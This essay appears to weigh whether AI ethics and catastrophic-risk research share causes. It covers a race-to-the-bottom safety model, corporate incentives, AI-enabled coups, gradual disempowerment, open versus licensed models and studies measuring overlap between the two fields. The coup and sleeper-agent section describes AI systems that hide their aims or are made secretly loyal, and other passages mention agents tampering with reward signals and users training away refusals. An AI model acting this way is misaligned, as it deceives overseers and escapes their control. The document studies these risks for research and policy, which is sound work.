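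Suppose firm A has a capability of 0.8 and firm B has 0.5, both firms know this, and enmity is 1, so A's success is worth nothing to B. If both choose total safety, A wins with a score of −0.2 against B's −0.5, and nothing goes wrong. But if B cuts its safety to just under 0.7, its score rises above A's, and it has almost a 70 per cent chance of succeeding. A can regain the lead by cutting its own safety slightly, so B cuts a little more, and so on.

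The cuts stop when B has no precautions left. B's score is then 0.5, and A stays just ahead with a safety level of 0.3. A still wins, as it would have at the start, but the chance of a disaster has risen from 0 to 70 per cent.

If enmity is 0.5, the cuts stop sooner. When A's safety level is 0.6, B expects a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets A win. To beat A, B would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 and would then expect slightly less than 0.3, so it has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

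| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each firm's capability is random. If capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

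| What each firm knows | Two firms, enmity 1 | Five firms, enmity 1 | Two firms, enmity 0.5 | Five firms, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More firms and more enmity generally make the race more dangerous in this model. Surprisingly, ignorance makes it safer, because when everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival knows that it has to take risks to stay ahead. Extra firms can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than risk-taking and firms know only their own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be highly skilled.

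The model explains how firms that fear a disaster can still cause one, because in it a disaster is as bad for the firm as for anyone else. It therefore describes most present harms poorly. A company whose hiring software discriminates against women, for example, doesn't suffer as the applicants do. In the model, a firm with no close rival takes full precautions, but a company with no competitors might still not test its hiring software for bias, because testing costs money and the applicants can't make it pay.

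Harm that falls on outsiders is therefore a better candidate for a shared cause than the race itself. It helps explain both the untested hiring tool and a laboratory's willingness to risk other people's lives. Competition makes both worse, because testing for bias and testing for dangerous behaviour both delay a launch. The two causes need different remedies, because liability can change a single firm's behaviour, while ending a race requires several firms to stop together.

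### What companies have done under pressure

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and her colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which the pause letter later cited. The paper warned that large language models were costly, damaged the environment and tended to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). TIME reports that Gebru lost her job after refusing to take her name off the paper. She says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned. More than a thousand employees accused the company of discrimination and demanded an explanation, according to taz's *Alternativer Nobelpreis* ("Alternative Nobel Prize").

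Google had an obvious commercial interest in the technology that the paper criticised, so the case is some evidence that companies tolerate ethics research less when it threatens their products. It is better evidence about who controls research inside a company than about racing between companies, because it happened two years before ChatGPT and a company with no rivals might have reacted the same way.

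Anthropic's pledge to pause fits the model much more closely. The company had promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the model, too, a leader takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough.

The obvious defence of the change is that a careful firm that stops will lose the race to a careless one. Whether that makes the world less safe depends on the other firms. If A in the example refuses to cut its precautions, B will lower its safety level only to just under 0.7, since it has no reason to take more risk than it needs to win. The chance of a disaster is then about 30 per cent, much lower than if A had raced. But if there is also a third firm with a capability of 0.45, A's refusal will leave B and the third firm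 racing each other with a gap of only 0.05, and the chance of a disaster will be 95 per cent. One firm's pledge to pause can therefore reduce or increase the danger, and A loses the race in both cases.

KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told a hearing on 5 October that the companies were racing to build technology they did not know how to control. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, said the companies had a startup mindset: "Move fast, break things, fix them later." Witnesses who resigned over safety are not a random sample of employees, and current staff from four companies told the same hearing that they were focused on safety. But the former staff had worked at three different firms, and their accounts agreed.

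Chief executives have said they want to slow down too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for a deliberate worldwide slowdown to let safety research catch up, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump dismissed the concern.

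This is roughly what the race model predicts, because each leader would prefer that everyone take more care but would lose by doing so alone. It isn't strong evidence, however, because agreeing in public is easy and companies that are already ahead would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together.

The model also shows why such an agreement would be fragile. If A and B promise each other total safety, B can still gain by secretly cutting its precautions, so outsiders would have to check each firm's precautions. But if they also published how capable each firm's unreleased systems were, they might increase the pressure to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that keeping capabilities secret can make trust harder to build.

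Competition may not weaken all precautions equally. Lazar and Nelson wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. A possible explanation is that some safety research also improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell, whereas a team that handles complaints mostly costs money. If so, the same commercial incentive helps one field's work and harms the other's, at least for a while.

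### Who decides what safety means

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, were mainly concerned with who was setting the research agenda. The British government had just put £100 million into an AI taskforce, and companies were paying for much of the research. Lazar and Nelson thought the emerging technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI.

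A company that pays for safety research will plausibly tend to look for dangers its engineers can fix, and it has less reason to ask whether it should have built the system or whether people should be able to refuse it. A model could pass every test such research produces and still help an employer spy on staff.

Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes the venture capitalist Mike Solana, who called this kind of broadening "totally absurd". He thought there was an obvious difference between protecting human civilisation and making sure that an image generator draws enough women in headscarves. He picked an easy target, since trust and safety teams also deal with much worse harms than unrepresentative pictures. But he is right that two problems are not one just because the same people neglected both. Lazar and Nelson's argument is also mostly about method, and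 a well-governed laboratory that consulted everyone could still build a system that learned the wrong goal.

Gebru puts more weight on the people in charge. In September 2026 she won the Right Livelihood Award, whose citation praised her for challenging the concentration of power in AI. 8 Sidor's *Expert på AI får pris* (2026) ("AI expert wins prize") quotes her saying we are about to give a few rich men enough money to turn the world into their playground.

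On 29 September Trump and several technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards. Gebru responded two days later in an interview that Democracy Now! published as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Truthout gave it a blunter headline, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). Replacing a chief executive would address the danger in Truthout's headline, but the new one could still avoid oversight.

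Gebru said that executives market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby to police themselves, which saves them from liability under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", the usual term for an industry gaining control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Her argument seems to run as follows:

1. Executives describe faulty products as an unprecedented and almost godlike technology.
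2. Politicians conclude that ordinary law on defective products, discrimination or copyright does not fit such a technology.
3. They turn for new rules to the people who claim to understand it.
4. The new rules are weak, and people whom the products have already harmed get nothing.

In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru suggests a motive for talk of both utopia and extinction. She thinks it carries a coded message that all will be well if "the good guys" control AI. She also points to the defence contracts and stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic want.

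The agreement of 29 September fits Gebru's account, since it is voluntary and largely lets the companies police themselves. Other evidence fits less easily. At the New York hearing, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that advanced AI needed regulation and were open to some of the council's proposals. According to a reporter on the public broadcaster TPT, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, but he objects to companies asking for more regulation, whereas Gebru objects to them escaping the law.

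If lobbying against rules and lobbying for them both count as capture, nothing a company does could count as evidence against the charge. A fairer test would be which rules the company supports. A rule that makes it liable for harm or lets outsiders stop a launch constrains it, unlike one that mainly requires paperwork it already produces.

Gebru's argument also supports unification less than it seems to. She does not believe in the "machine gods" that safety researchers worry about, and she thinks claims that AI itself poses an existential risk are overblown. In her view, the real problem is the power of executives, and an AI takeover is a story they tell, so there are not two real problems that could share a cause. A reader who thinks both problems are real can still accept her account of power, but needs further evidence that this power leads to catastrophe.

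Concentrated power doesn't explain every present injustice. A hiring tool from a tiny supplier can be as biased as one from Google. Concentration matters most when a few companies can set terms for everyone else. In Democracy Now!'s *2026 Right Livelihood Awards Announced in Stockholm* (2026), Gebru says she warned in her 2020 paper about the downsides of investing only in ever larger models and shutting out other ways of building AI. She also says these models depend on exploited labour and work taken without permission. The journalist Karen Hao, interviewed by Democracy Now! (2026), compares the industry to a colonial power.

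### Using AI to seize power

The clearest route from concentrated power to catastrophe is a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to obey them, officials have to carry out their orders and workers have to keep the economy running. AI that surpassed the best human experts could remove this dependence in three ways:

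- Singular loyalty. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force.
- Secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to the one after it, until such systems ran military equipment.
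- Exclusive access. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into computers or plan a takeover.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system before anyone outside has seen it. Without oversight, they could gradually start using it for their own ends.

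Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the computation in a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000. Even one million copies would give one person a workforce larger than most armies.

Nobody has yet used AI to stage a coup, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them, which makes it technically credible that an AI could be secretly loyal to someone. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to seize power would start with much smaller ambitions, but they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize it.

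The argument holds whether or not alignment succeeds. If alignment succeeds, the systems will do what the coup's leaders want. If it fails without anyone noticing, the leaders may win and then lose power to their own systems. This danger is therefore different from the one most alignment researchers study, and it is a concrete version of Wei Dai's worry about a few corporations with obedient AI.

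It also connects to documented present harms in a way that the race model does not. When Gebru left Google, more than a thousand employees protested. When Coxon left Anthropic, his warning reached the New York City Council. Neither company reversed course, but both protests depended on the companies needing people who could object or leave. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. Automation would therefore weaken a check on companies that already matters to AI ethicists.

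Secrecy is another shared cause. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN that treating AI as a national security matter takes decisions about it out of public debate and draws attention away from corporate power. Davidson and colleagues think executives or officials might cite security to demand exclusive access to the best systems. An ethicist who campaigns against secret contracts and a researcher who worries about coups would want many of the same disclosures.

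### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which, unlike after a coup, perhaps nobody is in charge. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Workers earn about 60 per cent of US national income and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending, so companies must pay people and make things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even harsh ones have to keep the population reasonably healthy and cooperative.

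If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. A company that makes a person approve every decision will lose business to one that does not. Wages stop being the main way money reaches households, so companies have less reason to produce what households need. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. The companies that profit can then use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

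Each step toward automation seems reasonable to whoever takes it, and no AI system needs to plot against anyone. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model of the economy, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. At the extreme, people could be unable to afford land, energy or food even while economic statistics looked strong.

Gebru blames particular executives, while Kulveit and colleagues blame the competition that selects them. They write that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". On this view, removing a reckless chief executive would achieve little, because competition would favour another reckless one. They also think that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough, because all the designers would face the same pressure.

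This account makes the strongest case that power connects the two fields' problems. Kulveit and colleagues argue explicitly that where an economy already rewards something harmful, such as a feed that keeps people angry or a workplace that treats staff as replaceable, AI could pursue that reward more effectively. Present harms from bad incentives would then be small versions of the catastrophe, which is a closer link than the same companies being involved in both.

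Oil states are a rough test of this argument. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and many are less accountable, although political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. Norway has remained a democracy, but it was already one when it found oil. If the comparison holds, countries with strong institutions may keep them for some time, and the outcome is less certain than the argument implies. But even oil states need people to staff their armies and offices, and AI might remove that need.

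*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of AI catastrophe, including Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness, because mass unemployment might bring governments to power that tax or ban the technology, and a financial crash might cut off its funding. A slow catastrophe gives people more time to react than a fast one, so Kulveit and colleagues need AI companies' influence over politics and culture to grow quickly enough to prevent a reaction.

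### A cause that explains too much

Cigarette makers and coal-burning power companies both profited while other people suffered the harm, and both had reason to play down the evidence. Cigarettes and coal smoke can also cause the same disease, lung cancer. Yet nobody expects the same specialists to develop nicotine patches, which help people stop smoking, and scrubbers, which remove pollutants from chimney smoke.

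A shared commercial incentive is not enough to make AI ethics and catastrophic risk one problem, since the same incentive is behind smoking, which is a separate problem. The incentive is real, but it is too general to explain much that is particular to AI. It would be more informative to show that a specific pressure, such as the need to launch before a named competitor, had led a company to skip both a bias test and a test for dangerous capabilities, but none of the cases above shows this.

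General causes can still support general remedies. Courts have made both cigarette makers and polluters pay for harm. The New York council is considering proposals to make companies disclose information about AI tools, require third-party approval for AI systems used in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines when AI companies break the law. Disclosure could help both auditors looking for bias and evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities. The whistleblower proposal would reward only reports of lawbreaking. Gebru's paper warned of costs and harms that were mostly legal, so a share of fines would probably not have helped her.

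In *Timnit Gebru*, Satyanarayana (2026) reports Gebru's view that the most important change for American science is to detach its incentives from corporations and the military. Many catastrophic-risk researchers work inside the companies whose systems they fear, so independent funding might benefit them too. But it would also limit their work, because outsiders seldom get to examine unreleased models.

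The harms that AI ethicists study can also occur without a profit motive. A Michigan state agency falsely accused unemployed people of fraud using MIDAS, and an army used Lavender. Public bodies have other motives, such as saving money or winning a war, and may be harder to sue than companies.

A public or non-profit developer would still have to solve the alignment problem. The race model leaves this out because it assumes that a firm can be completely safe if it is willing to go slowly. If the best available methods allowed a safety level of only 0.6, a developer with no rivals would face a 40 per cent chance of disaster however careful it was. In the example with enmity of 1, the race raises that chance to 70 per cent, so rivalry accounts for 30 points and the limits of the methods for the other 40. If enmity is 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 even in a race, so rivalry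 adds no risk.

The reply is that a developer with no rivals could wait until the methods improved. This is the strongest argument for treating incentives as a cause of catastrophe, because they affect whether anyone builds a dangerous system before it is safe to do so. But a non-profit can also hurry. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and its founders' reasons for building AI did not depend on shareholder returns. A government that feared a foreign rival might hurry even more.

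### Licences and open models

Even if concentrated power and competition contribute to both kinds of harm, measures against one can make the other worse. The table gives a rough judgement of four proposals.

| Measure | Effect on racing and accidents | Effect on the chance that a few people seize power | Effect on the power of today's largest firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging the leading projects | Fewer rivals, so less pressure | Raises it | Raises it |
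| Licences and closed models | A regulator can stop an unsafe release | Raises it, unless the regulator also watches the licence holders | Probably raises it |
| Openly released models | More rivals, and nobody can recall a release | Lowers it | Probably lowers it |
| Liability for harm | Makes recklessness expensive | Little, since a successful coup leader need not fear the courts | Depends on who can afford insurance |

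Some of the conflict is within catastrophic-risk research. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of competitors. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single project would make a coup significantly more likely, and advise governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. Both could be right, because merging teams could make accidents less likely and a coup more likely.

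The sharpest dispute is over open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps control of it and lets people use it over the internet.

Supporters of licences and closed models first point to misuse. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, and users can train away the model's refusals. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that training on a few thousand examples can greatly change a model's behaviour. If one successful bioterrorist could kill millions, a model that thousands of unsupervised people can run is a serious danger. A licence lets a regulator check for such dangers before release, much as regulators do with new medicines. Regulators can also exempt small models,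 so that only the few companies able to build the most dangerous systems have to apply.

Supporters of open models argue first that openness gives people outside the developer more control. Outsiders can examine an open model for bias or hidden behaviour without its developer's permission, and much of the research on emergent misalignment used open models for this reason. Small organisations can adapt open models to needs that large companies ignore. Gebru admires Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which builds language-revival tools on a small budget and runs its own computers instead of renting them from Google or Amazon. Openness also makes it harder for a few people to keep a powerful system to themselves.

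They add that licences favour companies that are already large. If approval costs five million dollars, a company with revenue of 20 billion can easily pay, but a research group with a budget of two million cannot afford to apply. Large companies also have the staff to advise on the rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists such influence over regulation among the ways a temporary lead could become permanent, because a leading company or country could use it to entrench itself.

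Supporters of open models and supporters of licensing both overstate what their measure can do about concentrated power. People who download an open model still need chips and electricity to run it on a large scale, so the owners of data centres keep much of their power. A licence cannot stop a government or a licence holder from misusing its own system, and the worst concentrations of power would arise from that kind of misuse.

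Whether to restrict access may depend on the capability more than on the model. When a single misuse can be catastrophic, as with pathogens, the number of people with access matters a great deal, so the case for restriction is strong. When the danger is that one group has a tool and others don't, as with surveillance, propaganda or cyber defence, the case for spreading it is stronger. Davidson and colleagues propose something in between, with strong security against theft, even by senior executives, and access to the most capable systems for several independent organisations. But governments would have to choose those organisations, and a head of state planning a coup would choose allies.

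## Measured overlap and competition between the two fields

Much of the evidence so far has come from particular cases, and people on either side can choose cases that suit them. Researchers have also counted papers to see how much the two fields study the same topics and work together. Counting could also help with the dispute over whether talk of extinction takes attention away from the harms AI does now, although attention is harder to count than papers.

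### What the papers are about

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, compares 3,555 papers that had appeared by July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything AIES and FAccT had published by then. Safety research has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expanded their earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

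The researchers listed the risks and remedies that each field writes about. One of them then read every title and abstract and labelled each paper twice, once from its own field's list and once from both lists combined. An ethics paper that received a label from the safety list counted as overlap, as did a safety paper that received a label from the ethics list.

Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, systems that fail when the data change, malicious use and weak regulation. The most striking overlap in their remedies is in learning what people value. Ethicists have developed ways to find out what different groups value and build those values into systems. Safety researchers infer values from people's behaviour, or train models on people's ratings, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

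Researchers in the two fields can study the same topic for different purposes. Both want to explain what a model does, and some use the same tools, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output. But an ethicist usually wants an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can understand and act on, while a safety researcher more often wants to know how the model works inside, to monitor or control it. A map of a model's internal components might help the safety researcher a great deal but be of no use to the applicant.

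The ethics papers contain almost all the research on managing workers by algorithm, collecting data without consent and involving affected people in design, while the safety papers contain almost all the research on agents that collude, improve themselves or tamper with their own reward signals.

### How often the fields discuss each other

Two fields could study the same topic without reading each other's work. To measure how much the two fields interact, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, the text of each paper and asked it to score the paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. Classing each score as high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2) gives four modes. The model could not score 19 papers because no full text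 was available.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers are disengaged, which is less dramatic than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other side, but their scores cannot show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper that proposes a better way to measure bias in credit scores and never mentions superintelligence counts as disengaged, even if its author admires safety research or has never thought about it. The study also has no comparison with neighbouring fields that get on well,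 such as heart disease and cancer research, where most papers probably don't mention the other disease either.

About 25 per cent of ethics papers and 40 per cent of safety papers mention the other field, usually in passing. Among these, 5.5 per cent of the ethics papers confront the other field directly, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers. One example in the study is Raji and colleagues' argument that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it does.

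The two fields engage with each other most directly over whose values a system should follow. About 31 per cent of bridging papers and the same share of confronting papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. A bridging paper might examine whose feedback should count in a safety technique such as training a model on human feedback. A confronting paper might argue that people's conflicting values cannot be combined into a single target. These papers disagree about the same question, which is better evidence of a common problem than shared vocabulary would be.

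Robustness, meaning how well a system withstands attacks and unusual inputs, shows the opposite pattern. A fifth of the disengaged papers address it, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confronting papers do. At the disengaged papers' rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would address it.

The lack of joint work on robustness matters because safeguards can interfere with each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* cites a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech biased language models against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than making it only one of them. An engineer who tested each safeguard separately would miss both effects. Researchers have already found a connection that few have followed up, so the lack of joint work is not good evidence that the problems are separate.

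The pattern for fairness is similar but weaker. Papers that bridge the two fields mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (47 against 35 per cent), but they are less likely to offer a technique for measuring or reducing it. These differences were not individually statistically significant, so they only suggest that people who bridge the fields prefer discussing values and governance to engineering.

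Between 14 and 16 per cent of the papers in each of the three rare modes discuss competition between developers. They largely agree that racing weakens precautions, and disagree mainly about whether anyone could enforce an agreement to slow down. Auditing and public oversight appear in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but in only one of the 21 from ethics, even though the ethicists' main conference has accountability in its name. The theme also appears in seven of the 26 ethics papers that confront safety, so ethicists who write about both oversight and safety research seem to do so mostly as opponents.

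### How far to trust the labels

These percentages depend on a language model's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by scoring 272 papers themselves, made up of all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is modest agreement.

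They then read the model's reasons wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, which shows that they often found the model's reasons persuasive. The higher agreement would be stronger evidence that the model scores reliably if a second person had scored the papers without seeing its reasons.

The sample of 100 disengaged papers is also small. Even if the check had found no mistakes in it, up to about 3 per cent of all disengaged papers could still be misclassified, or roughly 100 papers, compared with 163 in the rare modes. Disengagement would still cover more than 92 per cent of the total, so the main finding is secure. The counts of 59 bridging and 32 confronting papers are much less secure, and the finding about robustness depends on them.

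A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded whether the 163 papers endorsed, qualified, described or contested particular risks and remedies. Only about 17 of its 1,254 judgements (1.4 per cent) were "contests", which seems inconsistent with 32 papers having confrontation as their main stance. Those papers may accept the risks but dispute priorities, or the model may have labelled too few disagreements as "contests". Nobody checked its labels independently.

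The measured overlap also depends on how papers are divided into the two corpora. Venue determines which papers count as ethics, so the paper by Chan and colleagues on increasingly agentic systems is an ethics paper because it appeared at FAccT, though many safety researchers would claim it for their own field. Sorting by venue is simple and hard to manipulate, but it guarantees that some of the "overlap" consists of papers that appeared in one field's venues but might have been written by researchers in the other.

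### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration instead of content. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety terms, "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it matched both. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of the author's papers.

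Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. If people in two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, about half of collaborations would stay within one group. They also report that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, and conclude that the division is built into the structure of research.

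The labels are one reason both figures look weaker on closer inspection. The safety terms include "testing" and "validation", which could appear in a paper on almost anything. When Roytburg and Miller tried their terms on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the terms still determined each remaining paper's field.

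By these labels, 9.5 per cent of the papers and 51.0 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers are mixed. Half of these regular contributors may really publish in both fields, in which case the division is shallower than the headline suggests. Alternatively, loose terms may create mixed authors by accident. If one paper in ten is mixed, an author with five papers has about a 40 per cent chance of being mixed without leaving their field.

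The mixed authors also affect the 83.1 per cent. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because the paper would make at least one of them mixed. The calculation could therefore include collaborations between the fields only if it assigned mixed authors to one field or the other. The published figures suggest that it did, because 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links stay inside the field, and these combine to exactly 83.1 per cent if there are only two groups. Someone who divides their time evenly between bias and alignment would have to count as one or the other.

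Co-authors also get similar labels because a safety paper they write together moves both of their labels towards safety. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which removes this similarity. Part of the difference between the real network and the shuffled ones therefore comes from how authors were labelled.

The claim about a few indispensable papers needs the most correction. Roytburg and Miller refer to papers in their summary, but their results rank authors. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 86.4 per cent. Any large network of co-authors has a few prolific people through whom most chains pass, so only the 1.7-point difference has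 anything to do with ethics and safety.

The study's measure of distance does show some separation. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled, but they connect only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors. On this measure, an ethicist is slightly closer to a safety researcher than to another ethicist, probably because safety authors have more co-authors. The two fields are separate, but the gap is smaller than "over 80 per cent" implies.

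### What separate communities say about the problems

AI ethics and AI safety researchers could form separate co-authorship networks even if the two fields had identical problems, because recruitment and funding also affect who works together. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes a study of recruitment, funding and career advice in AI safety, which Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began in 2022. Many of the field's early members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Growing numbers of newcomers had no link to the movement, but they still had to pass through institutions it had shaped. A student with a safety fellowship meets safety researchers and writes papers with them.

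Researchers who don't publish together may still be working on the same problem. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues developed a theory of the atom based on matrices, and a few months later Erwin Schrödinger published one based on waves. The mathematics looked unrelated, they worked in different cities, and neither side liked the other's approach. Schrödinger then showed that the two theories were mathematically equivalent. A co-authorship study in 1926 would have found two communities, even though they were working on one problem. It is just as common for people who publish together to work on separate problems, as when the staff of one hospital write papers on both diabetes and broken hips.

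Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between ethics and safety are more social than intellectual. Their network can't establish that, because it shows only who worked together, not whether the work would have combined well. In the OpenAI experiment, one component of a model contributed to both abusive advice and hostility to humanity. That result is more informative about the problems themselves, although the experiment involved no ethicists.

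A proposed shared benchmark would test whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats groups of people fairly. The results would help settle whether the two fields are working on one problem or two. If models that improved on one part regularly got worse on the other, developers would have to study both together, whatever the fields thought of each other. Separate teams would lose little if the two scores changed independently.

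### A resignation becomes world news

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In the thread, which appears in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by 2030. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety and still thought its efforts were sincere, but he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

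Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Within days Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views, as Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (2026), and a week later they had more than 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction.

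Fortune (2026) counted this warning as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety from the leading laboratories since 2023. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. William Saunders had told a Senate committee in 2024 that he resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about AGI.

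Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say safety researchers were already anxious after the summer's hacking incidents and ready to speak to journalists as soon as a story came along. The public also learned that many executives thought AI might kill everyone and were racing to build it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think the researchers' response was so unanimous that it looked coordinated, but they doubt it was.

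### The distraction argument after Coxon

Critics of this attention say that it comes at a price. Their argument has three steps:

1. Journalists, politicians and the public can attend to only so much about AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes up a large part of that attention.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention, and less gets done about them.

Some critics think this is deliberate. Four months before Coxon resigned, Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies make alarming claims to distract people from environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Timnit Gebru made a similar argument in an interview summarised in MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* ("Why the apocalyptic talk about AI"). She thinks OpenAI uses advances in mathematics to impress people who can't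 judge them, and that politicians then hurriedly draft bad laws based on press releases.

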